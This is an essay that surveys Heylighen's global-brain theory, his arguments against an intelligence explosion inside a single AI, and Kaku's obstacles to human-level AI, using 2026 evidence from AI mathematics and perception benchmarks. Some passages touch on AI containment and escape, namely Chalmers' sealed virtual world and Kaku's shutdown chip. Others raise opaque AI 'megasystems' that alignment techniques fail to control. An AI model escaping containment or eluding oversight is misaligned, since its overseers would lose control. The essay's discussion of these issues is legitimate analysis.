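Taken literally, Heylighen's hyperbolic model would make innovation infinitely fast around 2040. He takes this to mean that the model stops applying at that point, because the system it describes will have turned into something else. Valentin Turchin, a cybernetician and Soviet dissident, called such a change a metasystem transition. One such transition occurred when single cells evolved into animals. As cells specialized, they came to depend on one another, which allowed them to specialize further. Heylighen compares the process with crystallization, and you could learn little about a crystal from a graph of how the liquid thickened as it cooled.

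Heylighen therefore thinks the speed of change will remain finite, but he still expects a system that includes all of humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems, with intelligence and awareness that we cannot now imagine.

Heylighen's claim is also hard to test. A prediction that innovation will become infinite by a certain year can be checked when that year arrives, but Heylighen gives no threshold for how closely people must depend on one another before they form a new whole, and dependence has been growing for centuries. In *The Third Story of the Universe*, Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) still consider humanity less well integrated than an ant colony or a beehive.

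### Return to Eden

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, described four abilities that a mature global brain could have, using words that theologians apply to God. He meant the words in a practical sense and expected all four abilities within a few decades. A HuffPost (2014) summary of his argument lists the technologies and trends behind each one.

| Ability | What Heylighen means by it | Technologies and trends |
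|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses, web data that machines can interpret |
| Omnipresence | being available anywhere at any time | wearable computers, cloud computing, objects connected to the Internet |
| Omnipotence | providing any product or service at negligible cost | robots, 3D printing, objects connected to the Internet |
| Omnibenevolence | aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | education, abundance, closer contact between people |

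The last row, benevolence, has the weakest support. HuffPost concedes that it is the hardest of the four to justify with a mechanism and relies instead on a correlation: people who are better educated, richer and more familiar with other cultures tend to be less violent.

Heylighen expected trouble on the way to this Eden and named four main dangers:

- Cascading failures, in which dense connections allow one breakdown to set off others.
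- Psychological parasites, which spread from person to person and make people lose touch with reality.
- Loss of human abilities, because people live in an unnatural and passive way.
- A conservative backlash against changes that come too fast.

He thought the system was too complicated for anyone to predict how much harm these would do. One of his precautions was a "global immune system", an idea he had already applied to computer viruses in 2007. White blood cells distinguish the body's own cells from intruders, and software could do the same for a network.

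Immune systems can cause harm too. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Owners had installed the software on many important machines to protect them, so one mistake caused widespread damage.

Heylighen nevertheless called his scenario "fundamentally optimistic", and offered it as a counterweight to predictions of doom from conflict, unsustainable growth and superintelligent robots.

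### Harm travels further too

Low friction helps anything that moves, including weapons, diseases and panics. Heylighen made this point himself in *The Global Superorganism*, comparing modern society to ice, on which you can go faster than on asphalt but little stops you once you slip. He was most concerned about processes that reinforce themselves, such as a stock-market crash in which selling leads to more selling.

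Heylighen answers that low friction also speeds up correction. When a product becomes plentiful, for example, its price falls sooner. Where existing corrections are too weak, he expects the damage to create pressure for new ones. Blood vessels made it easier for microbes to travel around the body, and white blood cells then evolved to deal with them.

This only works if the correction arrives in time, which low friction does not guarantee. In March 2007 Heylighen suggested that global communication networks might explain the period's low inflation and "surprisingly stable growth." A global financial crisis began that summer. The crisis does not refute him, because he had warned in the same paper that low friction made some processes less stable. But his theory is compatible with both stability and collapse, so it is of little use in predicting which will occur.

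Heylighen and colleagues cite the Covid pandemic as evidence of resilience. It killed millions of people and disrupted supply chains, but it caused no famine, economic collapse or persistent recession, and scientists who shared their work online developed vaccines in record time. However, the virus had reached most countries by the spring of 2020 and the first vaccination campaigns did not begin until that December, so the network corrected itself only after most of the world had been exposed to the harm.

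Ideas are even harder to correct. In 2007 Heylighen observed that gossip changes as it passes from neighbor to neighbor, whereas people can forward an e-mail repeatedly without losing a word. Exact copying preserves false stories as well as true ones. He and his colleagues now accept that simplified, emotional and false information spreads more easily. This is unsurprising in evolutionary terms, because information survives when people pass it on, whether or not it is true.

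Heylighen hoped early on that the web would learn people's interests so well that they would not need to type a query. Social media recommendation feeds now do something close to this, but he and his colleagues list the stream of information from social media among the causes of stress and confusion.

In his 2023 talk *The Third Story*, Heylighen used the term "techno-social dilemma" for the anxiety, depression and despair of the information age. He attributes these to a lost "sense of coherence", meaning that people no longer experience the world as comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. This is awkward for his theory, because he had expected the Internet to reduce confusion as it matured.

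He and his colleagues propose a new worldview as the remedy. They call religion the First Story and the clockwork universe of classical science the Second. In their Third Story, the universe organizes itself toward greater complexity and consciousness, and people can help by seeking cooperation that benefits everyone involved. Writing and promoting a worldview is deliberate persuasion, so Heylighen is not leaving this problem to self-organization alone.

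### An explanation or a comparison?

Heylighen calls global society a "superorganism", meaning a living system whose parts are themselves organisms. He asks how far it is useful to model society "as if it were an organism", without insisting that it literally is one. The political scientist David Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, quotes a passage in which Heylighen concedes that a weaker theory of evolution or globalization could probably explain most of the developments he describes. Heylighen claims that the organism model adds detail, for instance by prompting him to look for society's counterpart to an immune system.

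Heylighen's comparison of society to a superorganism suggests where to look for explanations. The explanations rely on selection, friction and stigmergy, and a reader can accept all three without believing that society is an organism.

Ronfeldt thinks the comparison has become misleading because its supporters play down conflict. In 2007, Heylighen thought the world was unlikely to split into rival superorganisms, partly because global communication would make people's preferences and standards more alike. Ronfeldt replies that the opposite had happened by 2025.

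Rivalry matters to the theory because organisms came to work so well through competition, in which bodies whose cells failed to cooperate left fewer descendants. There is only one global society, so this kind of selection cannot improve it. John Stewart, an evolutionary theorist whom Ronfeldt quotes, concludes that humanity would have to create a global superorganism intentionally. Ronfeldt objects that large blocs are already competing, but that competition might produce several well-organized blocs and no global brain.

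Heylighen relies instead on selection inside the network. Each firm or tool adapts to the others that supply it and buy from it, and he expects the whole to become more efficient and coherent as a result. This explains why the parts fit together better over time, but it does not protect the whole. Cancer is a counterexample, because selection among the cells of a body favors those that multiply fastest. Animals survive because earlier selection among whole animals gave them ways to suppress such cells, but a single global society has not been through any comparable selection.

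### Whom would it serve?

Wilson raised a similar problem in the 2021 conversation when he asked how agents that pursue their own strategies could form a system that works well as a whole. Heylighen answered with stigmergy, explaining how termites coordinate although each one is stupid. This example shows how simple agents can build something complicated, but not why the result should be good for them.

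Stigmergy works best when those who leave the traces want the same things as those who read them. Ants laying trails for their colony have almost nothing to gain from a false one. On the Internet, people's aims often differ, and they can often gain from leaving misleading traces. Once Google counted links as a sign of quality, for example, some website owners began buying links to push their pages up the ranking.

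Many critics worry instead that a superorganism would be totalitarian. Heylighen replies that a central controller would need to be at least as complex as everything it controls, so a complicated system works better when its parts make their own decisions. Soviet planners, for example, lacked feedback from the people they planned for and could not work out how many shoes the country needed. This is a strong argument against a dictator who gives orders, but a much weaker one against a company that decides what people see and leaves them free to choose.

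Heylighen also has to explain where the global brain's goals would come from. He says they emerge from the public's total demand, which markets express as prices. But markets weigh demand by money, so the wishes of the rich count for more. Ephemeralization does not correct this, because it makes people better at reaching any goal and lowers the cost of propaganda as well as medicine.

Heylighen accepts that markets ignore pollution and produce speculative bubbles, and that governments have to restrain them. He adds that voters can replace a bad government, but nobody can replace the global market. This is sensible, but it means that the benevolence of the global brain depends on politics. He most needs political institutions at the global level, but voters cannot remove global institutions such as the United Nations.

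### Language models in the shared medium

In *Collective Thinking* (2026), Heylighen is more explicit than before about how groups go wrong. He warns of "collective stupidity", which occurs when a group settles too early on a bad idea, suppresses dissent or defers to authority. After about thirty people edited a single document together, he concluded that correcting and deleting matter at least as much as adding. He left open how well people could work with AI systems in such a shared environment.

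In March 2026, Heylighen argued in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, that language models are not sentient and have no goals of their own, which fits his case against stand-alone AI. He also urged people to grow information in the age of AI rather than just consume it.

His own theory gives a good reason for this advice. Language models learned from the traces that people left on the web, including Wikipedia, so a chatbot's answer draws on years of stigmergy. But when someone gets an answer in a private chat, nothing remains in public for the next person to find or correct. Programmers have posted far fewer questions on the public forum Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. AI companies may train later models on private conversations, but then the trace stays in a company's product. Chatbots could therefore weaken the shared medium on which Heylighen's feedback depends,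 even as they make each person more capable.

Others also see AI as part of a larger social system. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's argument that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent, because they can do things that no individual can. Like Heylighen, Weyl thinks AI should stay closely connected to people. He warns that digital systems separated from people become dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

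The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) also argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain, but she is more pessimistic. She fears that AI services from different companies could organize themselves into opaque "megasystems". The usual techniques for keeping an AI system in line with human intentions might then fail. Stigmergy does not protect against this. Termites use it to build elaborate nests that none of them understands, and people in a global brain could likewise fail to understand the system they are part of.

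## Heylighen's case against an explosion inside a single AI

Heylighen argued in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* that no single machine could become far more intelligent than people on its own. If one could, superhuman intelligence would not need a global brain. He was responding to Chalmers, who had suggested developing AI inside a sealed virtual world so that it could not escape before researchers knew whether it was safe. The title compares such a system to a brain that scientists keep alive in a tank and feed with artificial signals.

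His case amounts to four arguments:

- Intelligence depends on rich contact with the world, which a closed program lacks.
- Knowledge and values come from people, so an isolated machine would have little to learn from and nothing to aim at.
- A program that keeps improving itself gains less each time and settles at a fixed point.
- Any advance that helps one AI also helps the network, so a single AI cannot get ahead of it.

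### Contact with the world and with people

Heylighen holds the "situated and embodied" view of cognition, which treats thinking as part of acting. Someone reaching for a cup watches her hand and corrects it as it moves, so she does not have to calculate the whole movement in advance. This exchange with the world has high bandwidth, meaning that the senses and muscles carry a great deal of information every second. A closed program has no such exchange, so nothing corrects its ideas if they drift from reality.

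The argument about people starts from culture, since a child with nobody to learn from would not reinvent arithmetic, let alone calculus. A machine also needs values because it can't improve a design without a standard for what counts as better. If it invents its own test of intelligence, it may keep raising its score without getting better at anything else.

Chalmers replied that Heylighen had expressed skepticism without really engaging with the argument's premises. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put an AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He admitted that this might take more resources, and elsewhere in the reply he allowed an extra century for it.

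Chalmers was more interested in Heylighen's point about values. He took it to mean that a lack of values would slow an explosion until it leveled off, as a shortage of resources would. But the only reason Heylighen gave was that values require a rich environment, so the objection does not apply to an AI that has such an environment.

This answers the claim that a machine could never have what intelligence requires. But it also means the AI is no longer an isolated program, because an AI with a body, a culture and intelligent companions belongs to a society. The remaining disagreement is about whether that society must include people. The argument from embodiment gives no reason why it must, since robots could have contact with the world and with one another.

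### Square roots and a supercompiler

The fixed-point argument is more general, because it would apply even to a machine with a body and a library. A fixed point is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. For example, taking the square root of 100 repeatedly gives 10, then about 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33. The results approach 1, which is a fixed point because its square root is 1. If the numbers stand for intelligence, this series shows a decline, but starting from 0.01 gives 0.1, then about 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, a series that keeps rising and never passes 1.

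Heylighen's other example is the supercompiler, a program Turchin invented that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Since it is a program too, it can also rewrite itself. In Heylighen's example, the first rewrite makes it about 2 times as fast, the next 1.3 times and the next 1.1 times. After three rounds, it runs at about 2.9 times its original speed (2 × 1.3 × 1.1). If the gains continue to shrink at that rate, its speed will level off at about 3 times the original.

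Squaring, another simple rule, gives the opposite result. It also leaves 1 unchanged, but if you start even slightly above 1 and keep squaring, the numbers grow without limit.

| Step | Square roots from 100 | Squares from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 446 |
| 7 | 1.04 | about 199,000 |

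For a number close to 1, taking the square root roughly halves its distance from 1, while squaring roughly doubles it. So a process can have a fixed point and still move away from it. Heylighen's examples show that repeated self-improvement can stall, but to show that it must, he would need evidence, which arithmetic cannot provide, that AI design behaves like the square root.

The supercompiler is some evidence, since it is a program that improves programs. However, it only makes a program faster, without changing what the program does. A supercompiler that runs three times as fast makes much the same rewrites as before, so it is not surprising that it soon runs out of improvements. By contrast, an AI that designs its successor may change what the successor can do, including how well it designs.

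Another commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out because they required each generation to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ, and enough steps of that size will pass any level. He accepted that someone could still doubt whether the next generation would manage such a step. That depends on his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

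This criticism is slightly unfair to Heylighen, because the supercompiler's gains of 100%, 30% and 10% are an example of proportionality failing, even if he did not present them that way.

Chalmers had two reasons for expecting AI design to do better. He thought small differences in design ability tend to produce much greater differences in what gets designed. He also distinguished climbing a hill from leaping between hills. A designer who makes only small adjustments gets stuck once every small change makes things worse, roughly as the supercompiler does. A more intelligent designer may see a quite different design that is better. He added that even if the designs reached a limit, speed and numbers could still grow. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

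But Chalmers also reported a parody that supports Heylighen's case. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley proposed a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since teachers also teach other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain may limit the gains. Defenders of the intelligence explosion therefore have to show that designing AI differs from teaching, and in 2012 neither side had much evidence on this.

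### Mathematics without a body

By 2026 there was much better evidence on whether a machine needs a body. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, all by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them.

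Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Some of the work contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and 14 other proofs needed repairs.

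One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts all of them on its center line. Before October, mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The model proved in 199 pages that no zeros lie in the outer eighth on either side, which removes a quarter of the strip. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, also found with AI, followed in November.

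These results did not require a large team of machines working together. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. (The zeta result was an exception to the usual procedure and probably took far more.)

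No mathematician has ever solved as many open problems in as many fields as this program, which has no body. Heylighen expected such a result only from a network. His argument from sensory contact is therefore wrong about mathematics, unless reading counts as sensory contact.

Mathematics is admittedly the subject in which a brain in a vat should do best, because a computer can find the error in a formal proof without looking at the world. An error in bridge design, by contrast, may go unnoticed until a bridge falls down. Games are similar to mathematics because the rules determine who has won. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself rather than copying human games. After three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

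Mathematics and Go therefore provide the measure of success that any learning system needs. In other fields, a system can often get one only through contact with the world. This makes Heylighen's argument about values stronger than his argument about bodies, because no set of rules defines success in medicine, politics or most of engineering, so somebody still has to supply the measure.

### What the models still fail to see

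Perception is a fairer test of embodiment. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy but at least one leading model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least three of four people answered it correctly, and they wrote three close variants of each, giving 544 prompts in 136 families of four. They put every prompt six times to each of 18 models, which were not allowed to use search or run code.

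The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires four correct answers out of four on all four versions of a question, they averaged 86%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. The order of difficulty for people was exactly the reverse of that for the models. On the original questions, people did best on vision, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, with 76%. The models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Only the order of difficulty is comparable, because the two groups answered different sets of questions.

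When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. This fits Heylighen's view well. A system that has misread a picture cannot correct the mistake just by reasoning for longer about its misreading.

However, the gap is closing fast in models that still have no bodies. On the strict score for vision, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 31% and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 74% and GPT-6.2 Astra got 90%, compared with 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. If good vision required a body, better training on images should not have produced these gains.

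Heylighen could object that looking at a still picture is not the kind of contact he meant. Someone unsure whether one mug is behind another can lean to the side and check, but neither the models nor the people in the study could do that. The exam therefore barely tests the loop of moving and sensing at the center of his argument. A better test would be whether an AI without long experience in a body can control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

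### Are these models part of the network?

The best defense of Heylighen's thesis is that language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and can search the web, run programs and send messages, so they were never brains in vats. On this view, the global brain produced the October proofs, and OpenAI's model is only the part of it that wrote them down.

The details of the mathematics lend this some support. People had posed the 4,000 problems and thought them worth solving. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The formal statement of its theorem takes only nine lines because it uses a definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean that many volunteers have built. This reuse of shared work is an example of stigmergy. For an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics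 and theoretical computer science*, people also worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts.

The defense is weaker where it relies on tools. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools and still answered nearly everything correctly, so they keep much of their ability without web access.

The larger difficulty is that the defense rules out every AI as a counterexample. If anything that has learned from people belongs to the network, then so does every human mathematician, and so would Good's ultraintelligent machine. Even if Good's intelligence explosion took place inside a single data center, Heylighen could still call it the global brain becoming more intelligent, and he and Good would then disagree only about the name.

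The meaning of "embodied" can be stretched in the same way. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment depends on taking part in deciding what one's body is for, how it is designed and how it stays intact, not on having a body and moving it around. A program that cannot move through space might therefore, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot. This may be a useful idea, but anyone who adopts it can no longer cite a chatbot's inability to move as a reason it will never be intelligent.

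Heylighen's thesis is worth keeping as the narrower claim that AI will continue to need a steady supply of new human ideas, problems and corrections. Such a need would prevent an explosion inside a machine, whereas a need to learn from people only at the start would not. If the narrower claim is right, a group of AI systems that researchers cut off from new human contributions and let train their own successors should make shrinking gains, as the supercompiler did.

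The evidence is mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that language models got worse when each generation trained on the unfiltered output of the one before, as Heylighen would expect. Contrary to his view, AlphaGo Zero improved enormously by training on its own games. The difference again seems to be whether there is a reliable way to separate good output from bad. Proof checkers provide one for mathematics, so it is a likely place for the narrower thesis to fail first. But an AI that writes better proofs is not necessarily better at improving AI, so whether AI is speeding up AI research needs separate evidence.

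### Can one AI get ahead of the network?

Heylighen's remaining argument is that the network can do whatever its best machine can do, because it includes that machine, and it has people and other machines as well. Any discovery an AI makes also becomes available to the network. This argument does not depend on any weakness in machines.

As a comparison of totals, this is close to a truism. A company with one genius and ninety-nine ordinary employees knows at least as much as the genius, but the genius may still be responsible for nearly all of its progress. In the same way, the network could stay "ahead" of an exploding AI simply because it includes that AI, so the argument gives no reason to think the explosion would not happen.

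Heylighen's argument could still matter in practice if advances spread so quickly that no single system kept a lead. That depends on whether an AI's owner shares it. In October, OpenAI shared the proofs and many of their Lean versions, but kept the model that made the discoveries to itself while working on a responsible release.

They also have to understand the discoveries. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things", some of practical value, "if and when" they understand the new ideas in all 372 cases. He wants to keep human understanding at the center of the enterprise. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026), and the company has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results.

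All this takes much longer than three hours. Meanwhile, the model had begun to use its own results before anyone outside OpenAI had seen them. One of its papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and four of the papers cite the zeta result.

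## Kaku: six obstacles, and a network that only carries messages

Heylighen doubts that a machine could become superhuman on its own, but expects the network around it to do so. Kaku is skeptical that either will. He thinks machines may eventually match people and brains may one day exchange thoughts directly, but he does not expect a sudden leap in intelligence from either. In *Physics of the Future* he put human-level robots "close to the end of the century" and gave six reasons why they would take that long.

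The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon answered all six obstacles within months of the book's publication, in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* (2011). The blogger jlcarroll, whose master's thesis was on machine learning, wrote a longer set of replies in *Roadblocks to the Singularity?*

| Kaku's obstacle | What follows if he is right |
|---|---|
| Moore's law will end | Human-level AI comes later, unless a successor to silicon is ready |
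| Speed is not intelligence | Fast computers achieve little until someone finds the right software |
| Nobody has shown that a machine can build a smarter one | An intelligence explosion might be impossible |
| Software and basic science advance in jumps | Nobody can date human-level AI from a smooth curve |
| Reverse-engineering the brain is slow | AI copied from the brain comes late in the century |
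| Machine consciousness comes by degrees | Machines will not suddenly wake up |

Of Kaku's six obstacles, only the doubt about whether machines can build smarter machines could permanently rule out an intelligence explosion, and Kaku says only that this question is open. The other five concern what might delay intelligent machines or how they would arrive.

### Fast chips and missing software

Kaku expected the gains from Moore's law to slow down, and perhaps stop, around 2020 to 2025. The reasons he gave Physics World were that too many operations in a tiny space produce too much heat, and that in a small enough circuit you can no longer know exactly where an electron is, so chips begin to leak. In September 2010 he warned Big Think that Silicon Valley could become a "rust belt", because few people would buy a new computer for Christmas if it was no faster than last year's.

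Cannon replied that exponential growth had already lasted many years and that he suspected it would continue, which is a guess in the opposite direction. jlcarroll made a more substantial argument that even if individual chips stop improving, engineers can run more of them in parallel, and that the brain is proof that an enormous amount of computation is possible on about 20 watts. This is closer to what happened. Kaku's physics was sound, and transistors did become harder to shrink, but the rust belt he warned of never appeared. Companies now train AI on many thousands of chips at once, and the computing power available to them has kept growing past his dates.

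Kaku next argues that speed is not enough for intelligence. A computer that performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, about half of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, need not be as smart as a person, because it may lack the software "to make everything work". Kurzweil agrees that intelligence needs software, so they differ only about how hard that software is to find.

Cannon answered that speed is one part of intelligence and pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that had just beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In Big Think's *Can We Have Brain-to-Brain Communication?*, Kaku called Watson a sophisticated adding machine, so stupid that you couldn't even congratulate it on winning.

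He had a good idea of what was missing. In an interview with Biographile (2014), Kaku said that scientists had been wrong to think of the brain as a digital computer. It has no programming and no central processor, and he described it as a "learning machine", a neural network that rewires itself after every new task. Today's language models are artificial neural networks too, so engineers found much of the missing software in roughly the place Kaku was pointing to, and they found it decades earlier than he expected. (The match is not exact. Most models stop changing their connections when training ends, so they do not rewire themselves after each task.)

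### Can a machine build a smarter one?

Von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. Kaku observes that von Neumann never asked whether the copy could be smarter than the original. A robot could give its copy more memory and more chips, but Kaku wonders whether the copy would be smarter "or just faster".

According to Cannon, the robot can instead become more intelligent first and then copy itself. Programs that learn already do this in a small way, since a copy saved after training is smarter than one saved before it. A program can also surpass the person who wrote it. jlcarroll gives the example of a checkers program that plays better than its author, and Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote such a program in the 1950s.

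These examples refute the idea that a maker can never produce something better than itself, but they don't establish Good's loop. Samuel's program beat him at checkers, but it could not write a checkers program, so the series ended after one step. The most relevant reply is jlcarroll's appeal to "learning to learn", in which a program improves how it learns. That is closer to the skill Good's loop needs, although such a program might still run out of improvements, as Heylighen's supercompiler does.

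Kaku's distinction between smarter and faster also matters less than he suggests. Computer chips switch in about a billionth of a second and neurons fire in about a thousandth, so jlcarroll estimates that a simulated brain could run up to a million times faster than a real one. At that speed, a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds. A scientist who thought that fast could transform any subject that depends mainly on thought, even if she were no smarter than her colleagues. She would gain much less in a subject like biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

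Extra hardware could instead run many simulated brains side by side. But jlcarroll admits that twenty people are not always twice as good at solving a problem as ten, so a machine that expands this way would face the same difficulty as any other large group.

### Progress in jumps

Kaku accepts that engineering often improves exponentially, but he argues that basic research follows what biologists call "punctuated equilibrium", in which long quiet periods end in sudden change. Nobody could have predicted the date of Einstein's theories by extending a curve from Newton. If AI needs ideas of that kind, we cannot use steady progress in chips to predict when they will come.

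Cannon replied that software was improving even faster than hardware, and that a government report confirmed it. He probably meant a report that President Obama's science advisers published in December 2010. One of their examples was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

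That is an impressive gain, but mathematicians already knew how to state and solve the problem. Kaku was thinking of problems for which the central idea is missing. A better answer comes from jlcarroll, who argues that the jumps are steps on a longer exponential curve because programmers build each layer of software on the one below. For example, compilers spared programmers from writing machine code, and libraries of reusable code then spared them from rewriting common routines. This resembles Kurzweil's argument about successive paradigms and has the same weakness.

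The history of AI since 2011 fits Kaku's description fairly well. The transformer was a jump that nobody had predicted by extrapolating a trend, and steadier gains followed as companies trained larger models on more data. But jumps can come earlier than expected as well as later, so Kaku's argument is a reason to distrust any predicted date, his own "end of the century" as much as Kurzweil's 2029.

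### Copying the brain

Kaku thought that mapping the whole human brain would take until the middle of the century because of the project's cost and size, and that making sense of the map would take several more decades. His precedent was the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped all 302 of its nerve cells and some 6,000 connections by 1986, but in his view they still did not understand how the worm worked.

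Cannon expects brain research to progress like the human genome project, which started slowly and finished fast because the tools kept improving. jlcarroll thinks the worm remains a problem because nobody can yet simulate a single neuron properly. The brain has a finite number of cell types, so once researchers can simulate each of them, they only need to scale up. jlcarroll therefore expects a working simulation of a human brain by 2050 at the latest.

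Progress since then looks more like Kaku's forecast. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years and the number of connections about every 2.9 years. If those rates continued, a complete map of a human brain would arrive around 2107 based on neurons, or around 2085 based on connections. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and Cannon would expect the pace to pick up. Still, Kaku guessed that the map itself would arrive around the middle of the century, so on these figures he was, if anything, too optimistic.

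Like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, this obstacle does not apply if AI can be built without copying the brain, as language models were. Slow brain research is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's merger and for Kaku's own brain-net, because both require machines that can exchange detailed signals with neurons.

### Consciousness by degrees

Kaku's last reason is that there will probably be no "big bang" in which machines suddenly become conscious. He thinks consciousness is a spectrum and that machines will climb it slowly.

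He developed this idea further in *The Future of the Mind*. The critical blog post *when king of science soundbites misses* (2018) quotes his definition of consciousness as "creating a model of the world using multiple feedback loops" to accomplish a goal, such as finding food or a mate. He explained the levels of consciousness to Boyle in *Brainiac Says We'll All Be Part of the 'Brain-Net' Someday*. Reptiles have Level I because they are good at judging their position in space. Mammals reach Level II through emotions and social hierarchies. Humans have Level III because they can plan days, months or years ahead. In 2014 he placed robots at Level I, with the intelligence of an insect.

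jlcarroll argues that this is no obstacle, because supporters of the singularity expect accelerating change, not a magic moment of awakening. That describes Good and Kurzweil accurately, though Vinge did write about computers that are "awake". A spectrum of consciousness also implies nothing about speed, since a machine could pass through every degree in a week.

Cannon suggests that machines may already be conscious to some extent, and challenges his readers to prove that he is conscious himself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in October 2026 that AI has become conscious. But an intelligence explosion needs machines that can design better machines, whether or not those machines are conscious.

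Kaku's scale is more useful as a forecast of the order in which abilities would appear. He told Biographile that robots would become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a rabbit, a dog or a cat, and eventually a monkey. AI did not develop in that order. Some models can prove new theorems, a Level III ability, but still misjudge positions in pictures, a Level I ability.

Kaku's safety plan assumed that robots would not make their own plans until they had a monkey's other skills. In 2010 he thought that robots could become dangerous once they were as smart as monkeys, because monkeys can make their own plans, and he proposed putting a chip in the robots' brains to shut them off if they had murderous thoughts. But programs that make plans arrived without those other skills, so anyone who waited for a robot as capable as a monkey before taking precautions would have missed them.

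### From the Internet to a brain-net

Kaku is much bolder about communication than about AI. He expects a "brain-net" to replace the Internet and let people send emotions, memories and sensations as they now send text. He told Boyle that teenagers would share the memory of their first kiss. He imagined fibers a few molecules thick that could enter the brain without anyone removing the skull. In *Mind Meld Not Just for Vulcans Anymore*, Knopf Doubleday's extract from *The Future of the Mind*, he also calls the idea an "internet of the mind" and cites an experiment that linked the brains of rats in the United States and Brazil.

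People cannot do this unaided. In another extract, *Excerpt from ‘THE FUTURE OF THE MIND’* on his official website, Kaku explains that the brain gives off radio waves, but they are too faint for anyone else to detect. But at Berkeley, Jack Gallant's group scanned people's brains while they watched film clips, and a computer used the scans to assemble a blurred version of what they had seen.

Imagined pictures are harder to read than ones a person is looking at, and for some purposes an e-mailed photograph would convey more. When Kaku saw the system try to identify a thought of the *Mona Lisa*, its closest match was the actress Salma Hayek. Scans show far less activity when someone imagines a flower than when she looks at one, so Kaku concludes that the technology will never be perfect.

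Kaku still regards the network as carrying only messages, however rich they become. In the video *Can We Have Brain-to-Brain Communication?*, which IEET reposted in 2013, he described the Internet as "simply a way in which minds can communicate with other minds". He dismissed the idea of a collective consciousness emerging from it as "a lot of gobbledygook", then softened this to "Maybe. Maybe not", and finally called it "pure speculation".

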